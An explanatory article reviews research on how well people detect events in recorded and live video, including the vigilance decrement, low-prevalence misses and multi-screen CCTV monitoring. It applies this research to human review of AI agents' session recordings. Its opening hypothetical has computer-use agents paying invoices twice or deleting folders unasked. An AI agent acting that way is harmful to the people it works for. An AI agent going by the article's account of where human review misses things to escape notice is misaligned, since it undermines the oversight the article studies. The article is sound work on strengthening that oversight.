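# How well people detect problems in recorded video, and what that means for reviewing AI agent session recordings

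## What a reviewer of recordings is asked to do

Reviewing recorded video means watching stored footage to find out whether something went wrong, or how. Police officers do this with security-camera footage after a crime, and a company can do it with recordings of its AI agents. For example, a company might have ten computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating a browser or desktop through clicks, typing and screenshots. The agents spend an eight-hour day paying invoices, booking travel and updating customer accounts. For every run, the company's software stores a session recording, either a video of the screen or a sequence of screenshots, which a person can later watch as a replay. By evening there are eighty hours of recordings, and a manager tells one employee to check them.

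The manager has not told the employee which problems to look for or how many of the eighty hours to watch. An agent may have paid the same invoice twice, deleted a folder that nobody asked it to delete, or typed a customer's details into the wrong site. Some of these mistakes would be on screen for two seconds, and others would look like ordinary work to anyone who had not read the agent's instructions. Counting her work as human oversight of the agents assumes that a person in her position would notice most of what matters. Whether she would is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of footage, especially CCTV (closed-circuit television, the security cameras in streets, shops and stations).

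### Four tasks that look alike

"Watching the video" could mean live monitoring, where the employee would sit in front of ten screens while the agents worked and stop any agent that went wrong. Someone who does this is an operator, whereas a reviewer watches recorded footage. An operator can still prevent harm, but has to follow events as fast as they happen.

What the manager has actually asked for is open-ended watching: going through a recording for anything wrong, with no particular event in mind.

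Suppose instead that a customer complains of a double charge on Tuesday afternoon, and the employee searches Tuesday's recordings for the moment it happened. This is question-driven search. Police work with footage usually starts this way. In guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, the first trawl for CCTV starts from the place and time of the offence and the descriptions of the people involved.

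Sometimes someone has already cut out the thirty seconds that matter, and the reviewer only has to judge what the clip shows, such as whether the agent pressed "confirm" before or after the warning appeared. Juries do this with CCTV. According to *The camera never lies*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who studied British murder investigations, defence teams deliberate over whether to show a jury moving footage or stills, at what speed to run the clips and when to add commentary.

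What viewers are looking for matters, as well as whether the video is live or recorded. *See no evil*, a review of research on CCTV operators by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, distinguishes reactive surveillance, where the viewer has a description of the person or vehicle to find, from proactive surveillance, where the viewer is looking for trouble in general. Some operators are told only to "look out for incidents". Reactive work can be live or retrospective. According to the review, the two kinds of surveillance use slightly different mental processes. A viewer with a description compares it with what is on screen, while a viewer without one probably keeps several rough patterns in mind at once (a pickpocket, a brewing fight, someone loitering). An event that fits none of these patterns may still be the dangerous one.

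Because of these differences, a result about one task may not hold for another. An operator watching live cannot go back to a two-second event she missed. A reviewer can rewind, but she has a reason to do so only if she noticed something. Someone searching for a double charge has good grounds to think there is one, so she keeps going until she finds it. Someone watching for any kind of problem cannot tell an hour without problems from an hour in which she overlooked one. A person judging a thirty-second clip is unlikely to overlook the event but may misread it. An experiment in which jurors misjudge a short clip therefore does not show how many events a viewer would catch in eight hours, and a good score at finding a face from a photograph does not mean that the same viewer would have noticed a theft nobody had mentioned.

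### What police reviewers do

The fullest description of the reviewer's job is in *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*. In it, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) surveyed the psychology of footage review for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. They had no formal analysis of the task to work from, so they gave an informal account and recommended that someone carry out a formal analysis.

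The job of reviewing recordings varies a lot. A reviewer may be looking for a person, an object or an event, or piecing together a timeline from several cameras. This sometimes takes minutes but more often hours, and a terrorism case may take hundreds of hours. The target may be hard to see, appear only briefly, or look different from what the reviewer expects, since a suspect can change clothes and a suitcase can be of any make. Much of the work is interpretation, because a camera records only a small area and the reviewer has to infer what probably happened outside it. The work is also dull, since little of what cameras record is interesting to watch, and few officers would choose it over their other duties.

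The reviewer can stop the footage whenever she likes, but while it runs she has to keep up with it. Stopping makes the review take longer. Davis, Forrest and colleagues (2018), in *Identification from CCTV*, gave London police and untrained volunteers photographs of two, four or eight people to find in a crowd video lasting a little over 18 minutes. Participants could pause and rewind, had no time limit, and took between 19 and 150 minutes, so the slowest spent about eight times the length of the footage. Writing down what one sees can take longer still. Brookman, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of CCTV during Homicide Investigations*, quote the CCTV strategy for one murder inquiry, which put viewing and logging at an average of one hour for each minute of footage. At that rate, a reviewer would get through eight minutes of footage in a full working day, but the figure is a planning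 estimate from a single inquiry, not a controlled measurement.

Hillstrom and colleagues point out that a police reviewer, unlike someone watching live cameras, knows that an event has taken place and so has some expectation, right or wrong, of what to look for. The reviewer has normally been briefed on the case. The company's employee also works from a recording, but her instructions are closer to those of the operator who must look out for incidents.

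### The basic terms, with numbers

The eighty hours make up 960 five-minute stretches. Suppose 20 of them each contain one thing an agent should not have done. The employee picks stretches at random and watches at normal speed for eight hours without a break, which gets her through 96. Her sample contains two of the 20, which is the average for a sample of that size. She reports four stretches as bad and is right about one of them.

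| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event a viewer is supposed to notice | An action the agent should not have taken; 20 in the day |
| Prevalence | The share of items or stretches of footage that contain a target | 20 of 960, about 2% |
| Coverage | The share of recorded hours that a person actually views | 8 of 80 hours, 10% |
| Detection rate | The share of targets in the viewed footage that the viewer reports | 1 of 2, 50% |
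| False alarm | A report of a target where there was none | 3, among 94 clean stretches |

She has caught one target in 20, or 5%, which is coverage times detection rate (0.10 × 0.50). If she had missed nothing in the stretches she watched, she would still have caught only 10%. This calculation is valid only if she chose the stretches at random. If she could pick the riskier ones, she would catch a larger share.

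Three of her four reports are wrong, even though she misjudged only about 3% of the clean stretches. There are so many clean stretches that even this low error rate produced more false alarms than correct reports. If half of the 96 stretches had contained a target and her error rates had stayed the same, she would have found 24 targets and raised one or two false alarms, so nearly every report would have been right. Whether people's error rates do stay the same when targets become common is a separate question.

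Experiments often set prevalence far higher than it would be in a workplace, which matters when interpreting their results. In *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, Mileva and Burton had students look for a given person in two-minute clips from a busy railway station, and the person was present in half of the clips. When viewers had one photograph to go by, they picked out the wrong person in 43% of the clips where the target was absent. At that error rate, almost all reports would be false in footage where the target hardly ever appears.

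Calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many targets the footage contained. Experimenters plant or count the targets, but a company or police force generally does not know the number because it has no record of the events that nobody noticed. Hillstrom and colleagues describe how other industries get around this by inserting artificial targets among the images that inspectors check, which gives a running score. They thought this was unlikely to work for police footage, partly because tampering with a recording could ruin it as evidence.

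### How review fails

Review can fail because nobody watches the footage. Brookman and colleagues studied the use of CCTV in British homicide cases, using case papers from 44 investigations, 144 interviews and more than 700 hours of observation. CCTV featured in 42 of the 44 investigations. In one, detectives wanted five hours of footage from every bus that had passed the flat where the victim was attacked. The bus company would have had to take 30 to 40 buses out of service to download it, so a senior officer cut the request to one hour. In another, an elderly couple living opposite a suspect had a camera, but a detective could not copy the footage without removing their hard drive. He was assured that the device would not record over itself for two weeks. The officer in charge decided not to call out a technician at the weekend, and by Monday the recording was gone. Police may also leave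 footage they have secured unwatched because no officers are free to view all of it, The Conversation reports from the same research.

The other failure is to watch a recording and miss something in it. In one case, a man was found dead in his cottage, and police had poor-quality footage of the outside of the building. Detectives who watched it saw no sign of activity that night and leaned towards suicide, an assumption that shaped the early investigation. A forensic scientist was uneasy, and specialists enhanced the footage. They found a faint change of light at the front door, which suggested that someone had opened it, and investigators eventually linked this to the killer going in. The detectives had missed this detail and then assumed that nothing had happened because they had seen nothing. The second mistake seems to me more worrying, because a recording carries more authority once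 someone has watched it.

These are individual cases from an observational study, so they don't show how often either failure happens, but they do show that the two failures need different remedies. More staff or longer storage would have saved the couple's recording but would not have helped with the cottage footage, which needed better images and a more sceptical viewer.

With a fixed number of staff, time spent on one remedy also leaves less for the others. In Mileva and Burton's first experiment, viewers who said the person was absent were right 80% of the time if they had watched the clip more than once, and 70.5% of the time if they had watched it once. Viewers chose whether to rewatch, so rewatching may not have caused the difference. If it did, a reviewer who watches everything twice would gain some accuracy but cover half as many recordings in the same time.

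### How much research there is

Hillstrom and colleagues wrote in 2008 that there had been "very little research" on how well people review CCTV footage, as opposed to monitoring it live, so they drew on studies of other inspection jobs and on laboratory psychology. They knew of one study that used footage to test whether reviewers get worse as the hours pass (the vigilance decrement).

The shortage has since eased for one kind of question-driven search, finding a particular person. Davis and colleagues tested 99 police officers and 152 other people on recorded video. Mileva and Burton, who wrote in 2019 that "rather little is known" about this everyday search task, ran four experiments. *Visual search performance in 'CCTV' and mobile phone-like video footage* (Mileva, Hancock and Langton, 2021) reports two more, which tested whether four photographs of a stranger help more than one. None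 of these studies had viewers watch hours of footage with no description of what to look for.

Evidence is also limited on how useful footage is to investigations. Brookman and Jones, in *Capturing Killers*, call the literature on this "sparse", and FCN (2022), the forensic science network of the British police, found "little published data" measuring it. The usefulness of footage is separate from reviewers' accuracy, and a police force could know one without the other.

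Because there are so few direct studies, an estimate of what a reviewer catches has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Laboratory experiments can establish causes by changing one thing, such as the length of the session, and counting how many targets people then miss. They tend to use simple displays and volunteers with little at stake, and Hillstrom and colleagues note that studies in real workplaces have found weaker declines over time. Tests with real footage can give a detection rate for particular events and viewers in realistically crowded and badly lit scenes. Mock-jury experiments can show whether people judge the same clip differently when its speed or camera angle changes, or when their own attitudes differ, but not whether anyone would have found the clip. Operational records, from police forces and from companies that review footage in bulk, can show how much material exists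 and how much of it people get through, but they seldom include a count of misses. Calculations can then combine coverage with a detection rate, as in the employee's one target in 20, and show which of the two limits the result more, but they can't correct for a detection rate measured on the wrong task.

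## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention

A viewer who notices half the targets in the first half-hour may notice fewer in the fourth. Psychologists have long studied this decline, which they call the vigilance decrement.

### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out how long airborne radar operators' shifts should be. Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip.

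Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the watch, but participants who took the break recovered fully. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used similar signal rates. In one, detection falls from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it starts at around 70% and ends slightly above 50%.

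Mackworth also had some participants wait for instructions by telephone as they watched. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but detection rose sharply once it came. Shalev calls the message motivating. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption and write that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted and encouraged participants, this result alone can't establish which one improved detection. Mackworth told another group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then expect more signals. They did no better, which supports the interruption explanation.

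### How large the fall is, and how soon it comes

In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) plotted the results of 37 studies on common graphs. All the studies used simple visual signals in a known place, so viewers were uncertain only about when a signal would come. On average, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all within 35.

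Many studies showed losses much larger than this average, and about as many showed smaller ones. The largest losses came from displays that kept the eyes moving, such as a clock hand that sweeps continuously and occasionally pauses. When the pauses lasted about 0.2 seconds, viewers lost far more than 10 points, but when they lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, losses stayed close to the normal range. Teichner attributed the extra losses to tired eyes rather than failing attention.

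He also considered the data poor. Few experimenters had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so he used the highest score in the first 30 minutes as the starting level, which makes any later fall look bigger than it was. But many reported only averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which hide the early period when detection falls fastest. The 10-point figure is therefore rough. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15% in half an hour.

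### Sensitivity and criterion

A detection rate can fall because viewers become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because they become more reluctant to report targets. Signal detection theory, which Donald Broadbent explained to vigilance researchers at a 1961 symposium, separates these two causes. It assumes that every event gives the viewer some amount of evidence that a target is present. Targets give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the evidence from targets and the evidence from non-targets form overlapping bell curves. The viewer reports any event whose evidence exceeds a cut-off.

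Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here "hits" is the detection rate and "false alarms" is the share of non-targets that the viewer reports as targets. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher c means the viewer is more cautious about reporting a target.

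Suppose a viewer's results over an hour are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | First half-hour | Second half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 70% |
| False alarms | 10% | 4% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The observer misses twice as many targets in the second half-hour as in the first, but she can still tell targets from non-targets just as well. She misses more because she has become more cautious about reporting a target, which also cuts her false alarms by more than half.

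The right remedy depends on whether the viewer's sensitivity or her criterion has changed. A viewer who has lost sensitivity needs something that restores it, such as rest, a slower pace or a clearer picture, and telling her to report more would mostly add false alarms. The viewer in the table could get back to detecting 85% of targets by reporting events she is less sure of. This would also add false alarms, which far outnumber the extra detections when targets are rare. If 10 events in 1,000 are targets, she would find 1.5 more of them on average by going back to her old criterion, but her false alarms would rise from about 40 to 99.

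### Which of the two changes?

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity (d′) falls with time on watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more cautious but that d′ did not change, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using the clock hand that pauses, found that d′ fell. In 1970, a review by Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies that found no loss of sensitivity. But in 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 later studies and found a loss in the great majority of them. The average effect size, which measures the fall in sensitivity relative to the random variation in the scores, was 0.71.

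Thomson and colleagues later argued that such losses may be an illusion caused by tasks that are too easy. When viewers hardly ever raise a false alarm, a further fall in the false-alarm rate is hard to detect. For example, as a viewer grows more cautious, her hit rate might fall from 85% to 70% and her false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 non-targets to 1 in 6,000. With 200 non-targets in each period, the experimenter will probably count no false alarms in either. The calculated d′ then drops by about 0.5 because only the hit rate appears to have changed, although the viewer's sensitivity is the same.

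To test their argument, the researchers had people watch a series of words and respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words were lures, which named animals without four legs. Lures appeared as often as targets and drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analyzed all the non-targets together. When they compared only targets with lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

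I don't think this invalidates the older evidence. Jane Mackworth and Taylor got plenty of false alarms in most of their conditions, and they also found the loss of sensitivity in forced-choice tests, where the criterion doesn't matter. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss can be an artefact, but they call a wholesale rejection of sensitivity losses unwarranted.

A third possibility is that the viewer stops looking for a while. Suppose the viewer in the table keeps her original sensitivity and criterion but daydreams through a fifth of the session. Her hits fall from 85% to 68% and her false alarms from 10% to 8%. The formulas give a d′ of 1.9 and a c of 0.5, as if she had become less sensitive and more cautious. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of one large study in which such lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

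A laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, recently found that sensitivity declined over time in one experiment but not reliably in another. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images and respond when one stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Over time, sensitivity fell and participants became more cautious about responding. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had participants judge every image "short" or "long", which let the researchers tell a wrong answer from no answer. Hits and false alarms both fell, caution rose, and sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. Participants also left more images unanswered over time, but this did not drive the rise in caution.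 Both reports are conference posters, and the images also stayed on screen longer in the 2026 experiment, so the requirement to judge every image may not explain the difference in results.

Across all this work, growing caution is the more consistent finding. Whether sensitivity falls too seems to depend on the task.

### Explanations, and the tasks that make it worse

Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, sort the explanations into three groups. According to resource-depletion theories, watching is hard work that gradually uses up a limited mental capacity. In underload theories, monotony lowers alertness and makes the mind wander. In opportunity-cost theories, the cause is motivation, and viewers shift their effort elsewhere as continued watching seems less worthwhile.

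These theories are hard to tell apart because exhausted, bored and unmotivated viewers all miss targets. Researchers can vary the pace, since overload should do most harm when events come quickly and underload when they come slowly. Rann and Almor had 123 people do a detection task and a simulated driving task together for about 12 minutes. Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, especially at the faster pace. They concluded that all three families of theory had some support, so the study doesn't help much in choosing between them.

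Another explanation is that viewers expect too many targets at first, then become more cautious about reporting them as they learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this. Teichner noted that participants usually practised with targets that appeared much more often than in the real test, which may have led them to expect too many. Part of the decrement in these studies might therefore come from participants adjusting to the lower rate in the test.

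Memory load is one feature of a task that makes a loss of sensitivity more likely. In an experiment by Parasuraman, some listeners had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the burst. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. All groups became more cautious, but d′ fell only for those who had to remember the standard at the faster rate. See and colleagues later found losses in a wider range of tasks and a less consistent effect of event rate. When people had to compare a feature such as loudness or brightness with a remembered standard, the average loss was 0.38 at low rates and 0.72 at high ones. When they did not have to remember anything, the loss was slightly larger at low rates.

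By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that sensitivity falls when brief signals come at unexpected times, and that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. The evidence on watching several sources at once is mixed. Parasuraman found that the number of sources did not determine whether sensitivity fell, and Teichner cites an earlier review in which losses were smaller with complex displays than with simple ones. But Teichner found larger losses in tasks that required viewers to look at one possible position after another.

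### Why rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used simulated luggage X-rays to test whether people miss rare targets even when the image stays on the screen until they decide. A skipped step in a video, by contrast, is gone in a second. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reports that viewers in the luggage experiment missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from inattentional blindness, the failure to see something unexpected while attending to something else, because these viewers knew what they were looking for.

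In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the leading account, in which a searcher sets one threshold for how much evidence she needs before calling an object a target and another for how long she looks before giving up. When targets are rare, she demands more evidence and may stop sooner. Research covered in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare.

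Other researchers have replicated the effect many times, including with radiologists and airport security officers. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz, cited by Caruso and colleagues, found that the effect came from a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target, not from a loss of sensitivity. Later work has qualified that finding. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses are slips that occur because people who almost always answer "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that button too quickly.

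The effect also depends on whether people get feedback. Song and Wolfe had people look for road hazards in moving scenes, and rarity made them more cautious about reporting hazards only when they received feedback. Lyu and colleagues found the same for novices and experts identifying abnormal blood cells. This is probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was right. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time can even become less cautious, and start counting doubtful cases as members of a category that has become rare. In visual search, withholding feedback generally weakens or removes the extra caution without reversing it.

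### Breaks, feedback and inserted targets

Breaks have the simplest evidence of these three remedies. A half-hour rest completely restored performance in Mackworth's research, and much shorter pauses can help too. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, which Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a version of Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they missed more targets and reacted more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both problems.

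Feedback also helped in Mackworth's experiments. Al-Shargie and colleagues review studies in which telling people about their hits and false alarms improved performance, even in a later session without feedback. This seems to contradict the results on rare targets, where feedback made people more cautious. Both results may hold because feedback teaches people what a target looks like and also how rarely one appears. The content of feedback can therefore matter more than whether people receive any. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, which made them report cancer too readily.

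Inserting artificial targets, which police reviewers can't easily do, has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. The only one that worked, adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms.

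Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the task instead. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in with the 250 real ones. Every extra display contained a T and was followed by feedback. With these additions, students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Grouping the extra trials in the middle of the task, with a T in half of them, worked about as well.

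The students then searched for either a T or an O, while the researchers varied how many of the inserted targets were each letter. Students' detection of a letter improved more when it appeared more often among the inserted targets. Eye tracking showed that the insertions drew people's eyes towards objects that resembled the inserted targets but did not make them inspect more of the display, which may explain the improvement. A further experiment indicated that the insertions worked by making targets seem more common, and not through the feedback alone.

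This limits the usefulness of inserted targets, because someone has to know roughly what the real ones will look like. The inserted targets were also frequent, appearing in one display in six. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train screeners and check their performance, and Becker and colleagues suggest that this may also help screeners find real threats. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

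### Limits of the laboratory evidence

Participants in these experiments usually know what the target is, such as a skipped step, a slightly longer image or a letter T. They don't have to work out whether an ordinary-looking action was wrong. In the vigilance tasks, the target soon disappears and participants can't rewind.

Participants in these experiments also have little at stake. Becker's participants and those in Rann and Almor's first experiment were students who took part for course credit. Teichner, who had been a participant in vigilance experiments himself, suspected that people cared less with every session. An airport security screener whose mistake could let a weapon onto a plane may try harder, but she also has to sustain that effort for months.

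Some methods that make measurements cleaner also make the task less realistic. Researchers want plenty of false alarms to calculate d′ reliably, so they use faint signals or add lures. Jerison, an early vigilance researcher, objected that people on watch rarely raise false alarms, and that changing this might remove part of what he wanted to study.

Hillstrom and colleagues describe weaker declines in real workplaces, which suggests that laboratory experiments overstate the effect of time. Tests with real surveillance footage give a closer comparison. Laboratory experiments could, however, understate the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues counted anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence, but breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Miss rates measured at 1% don't show whether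 people miss an even larger share of targets when they are several times rarer.

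## Tests with surveillance footage: time on task and number of screens

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) tested whether people who watch cameras for a living also get worse over time. Forty-two full-time CCTV operators watched a 90-minute video and had to report four types of target behaviour. The footage came from asset protection (guarding a company's property) in heavy industry, and the task imitated live monitoring.

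As a group, the operators showed no vigilance decrement. The researchers then tested 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists according to the kind of surveillance they did at work. Together, the 73 participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalists got worse during the session, while specialists held steady for an hour and then improved. The operators seem to have shown no decrement as a group because the specialists' improvement offset the generalists' decline.

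The specialists' training may explain why their performance did not decline, but employers, not the experimenters, chose who became a specialist. The specialists may have been better suited to the work, more motivated or more used to this kind of footage. Donald and colleagues discuss all of these explanations, but their study design cannot distinguish between them.

These viewers also raised many false alarms, so caution alone does not explain their misses. They probably had trouble telling targets from non-targets. This is hard to quantify because d′ requires a countable set of non-targets, and 90 minutes of activity on an industrial site does not divide into such a set.

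As part of the same research, Donald's *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance* describes a plan to maintain operators' vigilance by inserting graphics into the footage for them to spot and respond to. The graphics were meant to keep operators looking at the screen and prime them for the real targets, whereas the weapons inserted in airport X-ray screening matter as targets in their own right. Donald expected graphics of target behaviours to help and unrelated ones to distract. Any operators who saw the graphics had a livelier task than ordinary monitoring, so the test may understate how much operators' performance declines.

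Donald and Donald (2015), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, looked for behavioural signs that participants had stopped engaging with the 90-minute task. Most of the 73 participants alternated between engaging and disengaging, and almost a quarter disengaged during the first half-hour. A third never showed any sign of disengaging, but a person can stare at a screen while thinking about something else, so fewer than a third may have paid attention throughout. Participants who disengaged also detected fewer targets. They may have missed targets because they were not watching, or trouble making sense of the footage may have led them both to miss targets and to give up.

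### A four-hour session in which viewers improved

In the oldest long test, the psychologists Tickner and Poulton had people watch CCTV footage for four hours, with one ten-minute break in the middle. The viewers' performance improved over time, which was unexpected given the clock experiments. Hillstrom and colleagues, who describe the session, add that the viewers had no experience of reviewing footage and seemed to be still learning what the targets looked like.

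Hillstrom and colleagues credit this result to a 1973 paper, which they otherwise describe as a study of prison cameras. But they also describe a four-hour video in an experiment that Tickner and Poulton published in 1975, so the improvement may have been found in that experiment instead. Viewers in the 1975 experiment watched a single screen showing a street that ran away from the camera. They looked for particular people, whose photographs were posted near the screen, and for anyone stealing or transferring goods. Police officers were slightly better than other viewers at detecting theft and raised slightly fewer false alarms, but both groups were about equally good at finding the people.

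Viewers did as well when looking for three people as when looking for one. In a one-hour black-and-white version, they did slightly worse with seven people than with three, and considerably worse with twelve. When one of the wanted people committed a crime, viewers noticed the crime more often than they recognised the person.

A viewer's score changes over time as she learns about the footage and as she gets tired or bored. Viewers have little to learn about Mackworth's clock, because every skipped step looks the same. Someone watching a street has to learn how people normally behave there, how they look at a distance and what a theft looks like from that angle. If she learns faster than she tires, her score rises, and the effect of tiredness or boredom shows only once she has little left to learn.

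Hillstrom and colleagues cite research suggesting that performance is likely to improve with time only when viewers have to interpret what they see ("could be a weapon") instead of just perceiving it ("is blue"), can compare it with its background, and receive information slowly. They expect reviewers working on a single investigation to show some learning before any decline. This fits the four-hour session, but it explains the specialists' results in the 90-minute test less convincingly, because the specialists presumably knew more about surveillance from the start than the novices and generalists, who got worse. The specialists may still have been getting used to the particular site, though.

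Detection does sometimes fall over time when people watch video. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a Dutch literature review, describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants watched videos of actions, such as a person grasping a knife or a hairdryer, and had to report the infrequent threatening ones. Over time, they detected fewer of these and found the task more demanding. The task was probably more like watching a clock than watching a street, because participants repeated much the same judgment throughout.

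In *An Eye Tracking Study on Vigilance Decrements in Closed Circuit Television Monitors*, Azar and Al-Qaisi had 18 students watch four video feeds on one screen for suspicious events, such as someone taking another person's belongings, and measured their eye movements in two-minute intervals. Over time, the students tended to look at each spot more briefly and make longer jumps between spots. They were still watching the screen but may have taken in less of each scene. The eye movements alone do not show that shorter looks cause misses, and the sample was small.

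### Sixteen screens in a prison

Live operators usually watch several screens, and later writers on the effects of this often cite Tickner and Poulton's prison experiments. In the first, published with two colleagues in 1972, people monitored up to 16 screens showing scenes in and around a prison. The scenes had almost no movement, and viewers with 16 screens missed only 3% of moving targets.

Tickner and Poulton's 1973 experiment used scenes with a lot of movement. The targets were particular actions, such as throwing an object or parking in a certain place. The three groups of participants (university staff and students, experienced prison guards, and inexperienced guards) detected between 59% and 63% of the targets.

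Movement probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. A viewer watching a bank of still screens can look for anything that moves, but when people are moving on every screen, the viewer has to work out what each of them is doing. However, Tickner and Poulton also changed the targets from things that moved to specific actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of movement.

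Experience helped the guards mainly in the setting they knew. Experienced guards detected 87% of the events inside the prison, compared with just over 70% for the other groups. Since the groups' overall rates were nearly equal, the experienced guards cannot have had the same advantage outside. In an earlier experiment on spotting stopped cars beside a motorway, police officers watching three cameras detected nearby cars faster than civilians did and were more accurate with distant ones. But experience does not always help. According to *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013), untrained viewers are as good as trained CCTV operators at predicting whether events in a single video will turn violent.

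The 1973 experiment also compared different numbers of screens. Two later accounts disagree about the detection rates:

| Screens | Hillstrom and colleagues | Stainer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | not given |
| 4 | 84% | 83% |
| 9 | 76% | 84% |
| 16 | not given | 64% |

The two accounts almost agree about four screens. The 64% for 16 screens is also close to the 59% to 63% that Hillstrom and colleagues report for the three groups, who apparently watched the full set. The accounts differ mainly on nine screens, where detection has already fallen in one but is as good as with four in the other. They may draw on different conditions of the experiment, but neither gives enough detail to check this.

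An operator who watches more screens can detect more events in total, even if she detects a smaller share of them. Suppose that every screen shows ten events during a shift. With four screens, she detects about 33 of 40 events; with nine, 68 or 76 of 90, depending on which account is right; and with 16, about 102 of 160. She misses 58 events with 16 screens and seven with four, but if she watches only four of the 16, all 120 events on the other twelve go unnoticed unless someone else watches them. This calculation assumes that events are evenly spread and that dealing with one does not make her miss the next.

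Viewers in the 1973 experiment did better when all the screens showed the same kind of scene than when half showed the inside of the prison and half the outside. Occasionally having to answer a telephone lowered detection by a small but reliable amount, even though no call came in the minute before an event.

In the motorway experiment, by contrast, civilians watching three cameras found about as many stopped cars as those watching one, but took longer to report them. A viewer can still see a stopped car when she looks back at that screen, but she has only a moment to see someone throw an object. Extra screens may therefore delay reports of targets that stay in view and make viewers miss targets that soon disappear.

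### Town centres and later experiments

Wallace and colleagues tested people with scenes from town centres in the 1990s, and Stainer and colleagues report that detection again fell as the number of scenes increased. When Wallace and Diffley interviewed CCTV operators, 82% were confident about monitoring no more than 16 screens, and half felt comfortable with up to four. These answers describe the operators' confidence rather than how much they notice, and may be too optimistic, since Hillstrom and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how often they would miss visible changes.

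Counting screens may be misleading. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017), in *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, ran five experiments with still photographs instead of footage. In the first, 15 students looked at one, four or nine photographs of city centres that flashed on and off. In one photograph, an object such as a van or a chimney repeatedly vanished and came back. The students had four and a half minutes to find it, a limit the researchers set because some changes in the nine-photograph displays had gone unnoticed for over five minutes in earlier trials.

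The later experiments indicated that the total amount of visual information made the task difficult, whether it was spread over several scenes or contained in one. People who knew which scene would change performed as well as they did with a single scene. People also noticed the removal of an important object from a display of nine scenes faster than the removal of a marginal one from a display of four. Nine screens of empty corridors could therefore be easier to monitor than four of busy streets, which fits the 3% miss rate for the quiet prison.

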